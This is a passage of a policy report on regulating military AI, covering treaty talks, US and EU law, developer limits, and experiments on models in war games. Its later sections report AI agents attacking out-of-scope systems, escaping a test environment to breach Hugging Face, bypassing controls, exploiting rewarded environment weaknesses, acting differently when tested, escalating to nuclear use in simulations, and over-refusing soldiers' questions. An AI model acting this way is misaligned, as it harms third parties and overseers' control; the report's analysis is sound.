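Most of the diplomacy has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Governments held informal meetings of experts on autonomous weapons each year from 2014 to 2016, then set up a standing group of governmental experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

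The group's instructions hardly advanced. In December 2021 the parties told it to consider proposals and elaborate "possible measures" by consensus (United Nations, 2022). A later mandate, which a Dutch diplomat read out in Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The experts could therefore discuss what the rules might contain but not whether they would bind anyone. In 2025 the parties' annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to *CCW Report* by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The experts finally adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

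The parties considered it at their review conference, held about every five years, which began on 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a binding instrument. Instead, the conference agreed early on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The experts may recommend making the result a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", although the secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

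Brazil's ambassador complained that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", but the delay also comes from states that oppose binding rules. A month earlier, 163 states had supported a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly calling for negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision, and two more years of meetings will not remove those three states' opposition.

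States have legislated quickly on weapons before. They banned blinding lasers under the same convention in 1995, before any army had used them widely. When the convention's parties could not agree on a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, willing governments negotiated one elsewhere in about a year. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. If a treaty on autonomous weapons were negotiated the same way, the countries most likely to build them might not join. A developer that promises to keep a limit until international law catches up may therefore be waiting for a rule that its own government opposes.

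### Europe's exemptions

European legislators moved faster but excluded military uses. The European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, entered into force in August 2024. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems sold, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption applies to any type of organisation, so it covers private contractors as well as defence ministries.

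The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption. The Act applies when police use a borrowed military system, and a system sold for both civilian and military purposes has to comply. A developer that sells a general-purpose model to European civilians also keeps its duties under the Act when an army uses the same model, but those duties concern the model in general and do not restrict what the army does with it.

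The EU AI Act's preamble gives two reasons for exempting military AI. It says that the EU's treaties leave national security to member states, and that public international law is a more appropriate framework for AI used with lethal force. The second reason is less convincing because international law has no specific rules on autonomous weapons.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States was among the first to sign. Article 3 excludes national defence altogether. Parties also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, though those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions.

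Legislators considered military AI and chose to leave it to defence ministries and other bodies of law, so neither exemption is a clear example of regulatory lag.

### Directive 3000.09

American forces have had rules on autonomous weapons since November 2012, under Directive 3000.09. The directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires people to decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not to approve each shot.

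Three senior officials must approve a fully autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before forces receive it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. It must work in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. It must also finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get further input from its operator. If its operating state changes, for example through machine learning, the department must test it again. The deputy secretary may waive the senior review for urgent military need.

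The directive's text has changed little. An amendment in May 2017 only updated titles and references, according to the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). On 25 January 2023 the department replaced the directive with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The department listed consistency with its ethical principles for AI among the new version's main requirements. The Arms Control Association, an advocacy group, found this version "remarkably similar to the first" and complained that it still did not explain "appropriate levels". Machine learning had changed enormously in those ten years. The directive's principle may have lasted because it is durable, or because it is too vague for new technology to contradict.

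The directive does not cover cyber weapons or systems that are not weapons, so it probably does not cover software that only ranks targets for an officer. The department can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress, which weakens contract terms that rely on it, such as OpenAI's.

The update that the White House ordered in June 2026 was due by early September, with annual reviews after that. According to a law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI* (2026), the update might radically change the American approach to AI warfare. The department does not seem to have published a new version by early December.

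Other military guidance has changed more quickly. In April 2026, 19 months after the previous update, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes the doctrine's description of future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also says that the speed of war may require fully autonomous systems, and it calls for clear ethical guidelines but provides none. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

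Military organisation is moving quickly too. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the memo came two months after Hegseth proposed the command. The executive can act fast on military AI, and the delays occur mainly where a rule needs the agreement of Congress or other governments.

### What Congress proposed in 2026

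Until 2026 Congress mostly asked the Pentagon for information about autonomous weapons. Its annual defence authorisation acts, which set policy for the armed forces, came to require the Pentagon to notify Congress of any changes to Directive 3000.09 and any waivers, and to report each year until 2029 on the weapons it had approved and deployed.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the act for fiscal year 2027, as described in Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would write the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and add detail that the directive lacks. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The department would keep a database of failures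 and near misses. The draft would also bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, a prohibition that members of both parties had sought in 2023.

The draft largely accepts lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would have the department's operational testing office check whether the weapons work, but the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds the same year.

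Most of the text comes from a bill that the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons introduced on 8 June, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. It also includes large parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin had their own proposals, and Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would also have banned AI from targeting nuclear weapons, which the committee's text does not do. The committee's text is also less specific about protecting Americans from surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals.

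The committee approved the draft act by 18 votes to 9, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. On 14 July Senate Democrats blocked debate on the whole bill for reasons unrelated to AI. Their leader cited Trump's military actions involving Iran and the level of spending. The House passed a different version on 22 July by 219 to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. That version includes a programme for reporting AI incidents. The House committee had also wanted a framework for deploying AI models faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. At the end of July the Senate had still not started its debate, and the two chambers have to agree on one text before the president can sign it.

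This is a much better example of lag than the talks in Geneva, because both parties on the committee accepted the rules and an unrelated dispute delayed them. But if Congress enacted the Senate text, the argument from lag would no longer support Anthropic's limit on weapons, because Congress would have considered fully autonomous weapons and allowed them under conditions. The argument for the surveillance limit would weaken much less, because the committee said so little about surveillance.

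### Six doublings in two years

AI models improve much faster than legislatures write rules. One way to measure their progress is by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that this length doubles every 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Anthropic gave a figure of roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

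If rule-making takes T months and task length doubles every d months, the length grows in that time by a factor of

2^(T/d)

The new mandate in Geneva lasts two years. If the length of tasks AI models can do doubles every four months, it would grow 64-fold in that time, from one hour to 64 hours, or about eight working days. This result depends heavily on the doubling time, and with a doubling time of seven months the growth would be only about 11-fold.

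These figures come mainly from software tasks that a computer can check automatically, so they are weak evidence about weapons. Recognising a tank counts as a very short task by this measure because a person can do it in about a second, but a machine may still fail at it in smoke or among decoys. An 80% success rate might be useful in programming, where someone can run the code again, but it would be disastrous in a weapon. Armed forces also need sensors, radio links, trained crews and tested equipment, none of which improves 64-fold in two years. The measure is most relevant to cyber operations, where the work is software, and Directive 3000.09 does not cover those.

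Fast progress also doesn't make every rule obsolete. A rule based on how much computing power developers used to train a model can soon miss dangerous systems, because smaller models become as capable as larger ones. By contrast, a requirement that a person decide on each attack would mean the same thing after six doublings. It might become more of a burden, since a human would slow down a faster machine, but legislators could foresee that when they wrote the rule.

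### What existing law covers

Autonomous weapons are already subject to the law of armed conflict (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. It is illegal to use a weapon that cannot be aimed at a specific military target. If current models are as unreliable as Amodei believes, letting them choose human targets in a crowded city would probably be unlawful, so even a term permitting any lawful use would exclude it.

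The developer's limit may still matter because the department's own lawyers would decide whether the weapon was reliable enough. They would probably rely on classified tests, and a court would be unlikely to examine the question before an attack. The law also sets no fixed standard of accuracy and does not explicitly require a human to approve each target.

#### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but its Department of Defense has required legal reviews of weapons under its own policy since 1974.

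A good legal review could stop an unreliable weapon long before a treaty could. But each state reviews its own weapons, chooses its own method and need not publish the result. Lawyers also disagree about whether software that recommends targets is a "means or method of warfare". Retraining makes reviews harder, because a finding about one version of a model may not hold for the next. If a supplier delivers a new version every few months, reviewers have to decide which changes are large enough to require a new review.

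They may have little time for this. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth told the department to complete legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Ten days may be long enough to review equipment that jams or shoots down drones, but would be very short for a weapon that picks out people using a model whose failures nobody fully understands.

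#### Surveillance and data for sale

American law restricts domestic surveillance. The Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant for a search. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 requires a court order for most wiretapping of people in the United States for intelligence purposes. A 1986 statute bars phone and internet companies from giving customers' records to the government without legal process, with some exceptions.

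None of these laws clearly stops an agency from buying records. Companies that collect location data through phone apps can sell it to data brokers, who can sell it to the government. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read this ruling as requiring a warrant for data sold on the open market.

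AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the June 2026 memorandum restricts the use of AI for "unlawful surveillance against the American people". This does not restrict the purchases if they are lawful. EPIC calls the memorandum's treatment of constitutional rights and privacy law "lip service".

Of Anthropic's two limits, the one on surveillance better supports the argument that regulation lags behind military AI, because the laws predate AI that can analyse the records the government buys. However, Congress has known about these purchases for years. A bill to require a court order for them, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, was introduced in 2021 and passed the House in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. Some of the delay therefore comes from political reluctance that predates large language models.

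### Do private limits delay the law?

A developer's limit could reduce the pressure for legislation. If the main suppliers refuse to help with mass surveillance, a senator may decide that the problem has gone away and work on something else. The public would then depend on company policies that executives can change at any time.

The events of 2026 suggest the opposite effect. Anthropic's dispute with the department became public in February, and by mid-June members of Congress had introduced at least five bills on military AI. The dispute probably helped put autonomous weapons and surveillance on the agenda, though the war with Iran had also drawn attention to how the military chooses targets. The executive, however, reacted against the company, and Trump's order to end contracts with companies that resist his policies makes further limits of this kind more expensive.

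Genetic engineering is an older example of both effects. In July 1974 a group of American biologists explained the hazard of certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They asked colleagues everywhere to postpone the experiments until scientists had evaluated the hazard better or found ways to contain it. They also called for an international meeting, which took place at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The voluntary limit prompted official rules within two years. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that allowed most of the work to resume under safety rules. But the guidelines applied only to federally funded research. Congress considered several bills to extend them to everyone but passed none, probably in part because workable guidelines already existed.

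The biologists had an advantage that AI developers lack. The agency that funded them wanted their advice on safety, whereas the Department of Defense wanted Anthropic to drop its limits.

### Designing an interim limit

A developer that cites regulatory lag to justify limiting military use should treat the limit as temporary from the start and base it on a reason that could stop being true. One such reason is that the model misidentifies too many targets, since better models or better tests could remove that objection. A developer that believes a machine should never decide to kill should instead defend a permanent limit on moral grounds.

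The limit also needs a review date. The White House wants the department to review Directive 3000.09 once a year, but if task length doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year and a little less than threefold in six months. Reviewing the limit every six months, and whenever the developer offers the military a substantially new model, would keep it reasonably current without making customers renegotiate constantly.

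Last, the developer has to specify what conditions would lift the limit and who decides whether they have been met. The developer shouldn't be the only judge, because it may want the revenue from lifting the limit or the good reputation from keeping it. The department has an interest in the answer too. An outside evaluator with security clearance could test the model in military conditions and report to both.

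For Anthropic's two limits, the terms might look like this:

| | Fully autonomous weapons | Mass surveillance of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Current models are too unreliable, and safeguards are inadequate | The law on buying data predates AI that can combine it |
| Review | Every six months and with each major model | Every six months and after any relevant statute or court ruling |
| Condition for lifting | An independent evaluator finds that the weapon meets an agreed error rate in realistic tests, and binding rules require human supervision | Congress decides when agencies may buy and analyse Americans' data |

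Amodei has given similar reasons, but his February 2026 statement set no review date and no test for ending either limit. Adding both would help the department plan. It would also let outsiders distinguish a limit that ended as promised from one that a company abandoned, as some companies have done with earlier pledges on military work.

Hegseth's counter-drone memo is a useful model for how a developer could handle the department's requests for exceptions. Under the memo, officials who reject a commander's request must sign an explanation, and they grant interim or time-limited approval while the paperwork continues if tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. A developer could similarly require a named executive to answer each request by a fixed date with written reasons, and let that executive allow a limited trial.

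The hardest case is when the limit comes up for review and Congress still hasn't acted. If the developer renews the limit each time, it becomes permanent without anyone having argued that it should be. If the limit lapses automatically, the department can wait for the deadline, and its allies in Congress have a reason to block legislation until then. It seems better to let the developer renew the limit only if it shows again that the harm is serious and that the law still doesn't address it. A bill stalled by a dispute over Iran would support renewal, but a recorded vote to permit the use would not. A developer that still refused after such a vote would have to argue that allowing the use would make it complicit, or rely on what it knows about its model.

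## Experiments: what developers know about their models in military tasks

Amodei wrote in his 15 January 2026 email to the department that Anthropic's limits came from understanding its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted this passage in its August order. An edge case is an unusual situation near the limits of what a system can handle, and a failure mode is a characteristic way a system goes wrong. The argument from knowledge depends on whether Anthropic understands these things better than the department does.

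### The model, the mission and the enemy

Suppose an air force wants to use a model to pick out missile launchers in drone footage. Whether this is safe depends on the model, the mission and the enemy, and different people know about each.

The developer knows most about the model. It chose how to train the model, ran tests that it may not have published, and sees how civilian customers use the product. The armed forces know the mission, including what the footage will look like, how long an officer will have to check each answer and what harm a mistake would do. They keep much of this secret, and Anthropic cannot read the department's prompts. Intelligence services know something about the enemy, such as whether it builds decoys or parks launchers beside hospitals. Nobody knows this completely, because the enemy changes its behaviour once it learns what the model looks for.

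The failure rate in use combines all three:

failure rate = sum over all conditions of (how often the condition occurs × how often the model fails in it)

Suppose the model is wrong about 1% of ordinary images and 20% of images that contain decoys. If decoys appear in 5% of images, it fails about 2% of the time. If the enemy learns of the weakness and puts decoys in 60% of images, the failure rate rises to about 12%, although the model has not changed. A developer can measure the 1% and the 20% if it thinks to test decoys, but it has little idea whether the enemy will use them in 5% of images or 60%. Amodei could therefore be right about Claude's failure modes without knowing how often Claude would fail in a war.

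### Models in simulated nuclear crises

Most public experiments on models and war are games in which a model plays a government. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024), an early example, found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Those models are long out of date.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear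 war. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one and disclosed this only to the side that had made the choice.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages fit 14 appearances per model, counting both sides when a model played itself. Gemini's 7% is thus one deliberate case. GPT-5.2's 14% is two cases, both caused by accidents, though the model had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Payne also reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games, but those signals include alerts and posturing, so the figure is not a rate of nuclear use.

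Claude started no all-out wars in its 14 games, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. If the games were independent, a model that starts such a war in 19% of games would still have about a 5% chance of starting none in 14. Although 14 games can reveal a common failure, they are too few to rule out a rare one, and with nuclear weapons even a rare failure would be catastrophic.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its appearances in games without a deadline, but in every game that had one. Payne warns that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Still, anyone who tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have thought it restrained to the point of passivity. This edge case matters to a military customer, and it was found by Payne, an academic at King's College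 London, rather than by the developer.

None of the models chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the opponent, even when losing. They de-escalated only by acting less aggressively.

These results don't show that a model would recommend nuclear strikes to a real president. Payne gave the models characters to play, and one of the two leaders liked taking risks, so some of the aggression may have come from playing the role. The models also made the decisions themselves, whereas armed forces are more likely to ask them for summaries and options. No people played the game, so it cannot show whether officers would have been more careful under the same rules.

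Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, did compare models with human experts. They ran a war game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China with 214 national security experts, and had models simulate the same teams. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but differed significantly in individual actions and strategic tendencies. The simulated team discussions had a "farcical harmony", with none of the quality of a real argument. Payne summarises the study more harshly, saying that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and easily swayed by how the scenario was described. On either reading, a staff officer who consulted a simulated team would miss the disagreements that make war games useful.

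Outside researchers are still extending this work. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers decisions about proliferation and arms control as well as escalation.

### Knowing the law and choosing targets

Models do well when asked directly about the law. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) put 519 questions about the law of war and rules of engagement to 21 models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 had the highest average accuracy, 95.4%, and the weakest model listed, Mistral 7B, reached 81.1%.

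Simulated conflicts can reveal model behavior that a written examination in the law of war would miss. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts in three regions of the world, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 as the decision-makers. All three models ordered strikes on civilian objects, which the law of war forbids, and their breach rates ranged from 16.7% to 66.7%. They also became more tolerant of civilian deaths as a crisis went on. The study's measure of simulated casualties rose from an average of 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

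The number of civilian strikes selected also varied by model, averaging 3.47 per simulation for LLaMA 3.1 and 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. An army could turn to LLaMA if other suppliers refused, because Meta publishes its weights. A developer that withdraws because its model is unreliable should therefore ask how reliable the replacement will be.

Drinkall does not claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave. He tested ordinary commercial models, which picked actions from a written list. A model that orders a strike on a power station in a text game has shown poor judgement, but it has not misidentified the target. Neither experiment measured whether a model can tell a soldier from a farmer on video, which a fully autonomous weapon would often have to do. The experiments therefore support Amodei's general claim that current models are unreliable in matters of life and death,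 but they do not test Claude in the use he refuses to allow.

### When a model refuses a soldier

A model can also fail by refusing too much. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, asked US Army veterans to write questions that soldiers commonly ask but that a model might treat as unsafe. The main question writer had spent 20 years in the special forces. The researchers put the 221 questions to 31 publicly available models. Outright refusals ranged from 25.8% for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. GPT-5.2 refused 95.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 45.1% and gave evasive or blank responses to some others, so it answered only 39.2%.

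These figures warrant caution because the veterans chose questions that models seemed likely to refuse, and because the researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and benefits if general-purpose ones look unsuitable. In *ARMOR 2025*, by contrast, the highest listed refusal rate was 1.7%. GPT-5 Mini, which was tested in both studies, averaged 94.3% accuracy on the questions about the law of war but refused 94.7% of the veterans' questions. Both results can be correct, because a question about how to treat a detainee sounds different from one about terrorist tactics. Neither study measures how often a model refuses in ordinary military work.

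Even rare refusals can do harm, because a soldier who gets no answer may guess. *ARMOR 2025* notes that refusals tend to concentrate in questions with serious consequences, such as when soldiers may open fire.

This drawback arises largely because developers know little about the mission. A question about terrorist tactics may look alarming if anyone could be asking it, but an army knows that the person asking has to defend a base. Training a model to refuse questions that would be dangerous to answer for the public can therefore be a mistake in military use, and the army is better placed than the developer to recognise that mistake.

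A buyer also learns little about how cautious a model is from how often it refuses. GPT-5.2 refused 95% of the veterans' questions, but it used tactical nuclear weapons in every one of Payne's games that had a deadline.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

An agent is a model that uses other software to carry out a task in many steps. Armed forces need agents to stay within their instructions, but the evidence from 2026 on this is poor.

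On 28 September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unrequested attacks in simulations. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. When testers rewrote the instructions to state exactly which parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked other parts. It often asked for permission, received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval.

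AISI had switched off the safeguards OpenAI uses to block such activity, and it warned that Astra may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently as a result. But a commander who gives a model a list of permitted targets would want to know that a leading model sometimes ignored a much simpler boundary.

OpenAI's own tests had ranked the two models the other way round. In realistic browsing and office settings, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions or get round controls. Both results may be accurate, since the settings were so different. On 9 September the company updated its safety report on the model, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), to warn that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The warning is useful to defence ministries too, because few developers have tested their models in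 battlefield settings.

#### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breach mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. The agents bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and also compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems.

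OpenAI had the information it needed to stop the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw models reaching the internet from their closed test environment in late May, and that a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but the tests continued. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. A developer's knowledge of its models does not work as a safeguard if only one team has it and others keep running the tests.

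OpenAI also did not know at first that its own agents were responsible. Willison (2026) describes how the company found out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked for compromised credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers are the first to know their models' failure modes.

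But the aftermath shows what a developer can learn that others can't. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. An outside tester could have seen the agents breaking out, but not why they had learned to do so. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI, also investigated the breach, but they had to spend six days on OpenAI's premises to do it, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Outsiders can evidently learn much of what a developer knows, but only if the developer gives them access.

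#### Surprises elsewhere

Anthropic, which told the department it understood its models' edge cases, also failed to prevent one. Later in July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its cybersecurity tests, because someone had misconfigured a test environment and left it connected to the internet.

Government testers have done no better. On 28 July AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The institute also spent five months building its hardest simulated network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, the fastest in just over five hours, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra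 cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Amodei's supporters could say that these surprises strengthen his case, because nobody should let a model decide whom to kill if even its makers cannot predict what it will do. That is a good argument for caution, but it gives the developer no special authority to set the limit. It depends on nobody being able to predict the model, so a general or a senator could make it just as well.

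### What the department can find out for itself

When the department and the cloud providers test a new Claude model, they give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with model baselines and people's answers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that, outside the negotiations over limits, Anthropic had heard only praise from government customers for Claude's performance. That praise is not evidence of how Claude would perform in autonomous weapons, which Anthropic's terms excluded.

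Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, justified designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk by writing that the department would have to operate a "black box" that could contain hidden biases. If the department's testers cannot find such biases, it depends on the developer's knowledge and has good reason to listen when the developer says a use is unsafe. If they can find them, this argument for listening to developers is weaker, but so is Michael's reason for fearing the model. The court noted that the government had not explained in the record why testing would miss the biases.

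Testing for rare failures is slow, whoever does it. As a rule of thumb, if a system gets through n independent trials without failing, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that a weapon chooses a wrong target less than once in a thousand attacks, they would need about 3,000 trials without a mistake. They would have to repeat many of these trials whenever the developer supplied a new version or the enemy changed its tactics.

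The armed forces are better equipped than a developer to run such trials. They have the actual sensors, ranges on which to use them, and classified information about foreign equipment and decoys. They can also test the whole weapon, in which the language model may be only one part. If a model misidentifies 5% of targets and a separate radar check catches 90% of those errors, the weapon misidentifies only 0.5% of targets. But the radar check adds little if the decoys that fool the model usually fool the radar too. War games and the developer's own tests would not show which is true, so the assembled weapon has to be tested.

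A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, and its developer can look for this during training. OpenAI, for example, studies cases in which a model's written reasoning turns to how it will be graded. Military testers who receive a finished model would find it harder than the developer to tell whether 3,000 good results reflect how the model will behave in combat. A developer that finds its model behaves better when tested should tell its customer, even if the developer doesn't object to the use.

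### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic has already pooled knowledge with a government once, in a related field. In August 2025 it announced a classifier it had built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The classifier is meant to separate conversations that could help someone build a nuclear weapon from harmless ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy.

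Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA could easily have built the classifier alone. The most dangerous details of weapon design are secret, so Anthropic's staff could not be sure which questions should worry them. The NNSA knew which questions were dangerous, but it did not know how people talk to Claude, and Anthropic did not want to hand over its customers' conversations. The agency therefore supplied warning signs that it could share with uncleared staff. Anthropic used them to build the classifier and tested it on artificial conversations. Anthropic reported about 96% accuracy in preliminary tests and began using the classifier on Claude's traffic.

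That accuracy is less impressive when dangerous conversations are rare. If one conversation in 100,000 were dangerous and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, it would raise about a thousand false alarms for every real case, so someone would need to check further before acting on a flag. The classifier also addresses misuse by Claude's other customers and does not restrict the armed forces.

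The same method could help outside evaluators decide when an interim limit on a military use should end. The department could give them its decoy images and mission rules, and the developer could give them its records of training and known failures, so neither side would need to show the other everything it knows. But this requires goodwill between the government and the developer. In March 2026, after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the NNSA sent the company stop-work orders and told its own teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models.

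### "Not reliable enough yet" and "wrong in principle"

A developer's knowledge of its model can support a limit based on reliability, as Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons mostly is. Anthropic can produce evidence that Claude is unreliable, and the department can check it. The public experiments do not settle whether Claude is reliable, but they give the department good reason to ask for proof of reliability before it deploys a fully autonomous weapon, as its own Directive 3000.09 already requires.

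The same knowledge gives much less support to the limit on surveillance. Anthropic made one claim about the model's behaviour, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. A test could confirm this, and better training might correct it. But Anthropic's main reason for the limit was that the law does not address what AI makes possible, and a developer's tests have no bearing on that. If Claude did exactly what officials asked, mass surveillance would become more effective, which anyone who fears it would consider worse.

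Experiments also cannot show that a use is wrong in principle. Measuring error rates could not confirm or refute the Catholic theologians' view of autonomous weapons, for example. Anthropic also relies partly on principle. It told the court that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". A company may act on its values, but it cannot claim that its engineers' expertise makes those values more authoritative than other people's.

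A developer that bases its case on what it knows about its models also has to accept inconvenient evidence. The clearest failures of 2026 occurred in cyber operations, a use that Anthropic allowed the department. Anthropic could reply that the agents ran with reduced safeguards or in badly configured tests, but it would ask for better test results if a defence ministry excused a weapon's failures that way.

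## Case study: Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense is the fullest test so far of a developer's limits on military use. It is also the best documented, because both sides had to defend themselves in court. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts, most of them undisputed, in her order of 27 August 2026. By her account, Anthropic's limits caused no recorded problems for nearly two years. The day after Anthropic publicly refused to drop them, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

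### Two years without complaint

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprints an order in which appeals judges linked the department's early use to "various military operations". The department's terms always contained the two disputed limits.

Officials knew about both limits and kept expanding their use of Claude. In June 2025 the department and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other federal agencies, cleared Claude for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified data. The agreement worth up to $200 million followed in July. In August the GSA arranged to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of government. Nobody in the department recorded a supply-chain concern about Anthropic before 2 March 2026.

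The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department's demand for "all lawful uses" covered its contractors and subcontractors as well as its staff.

### The winter negotiations

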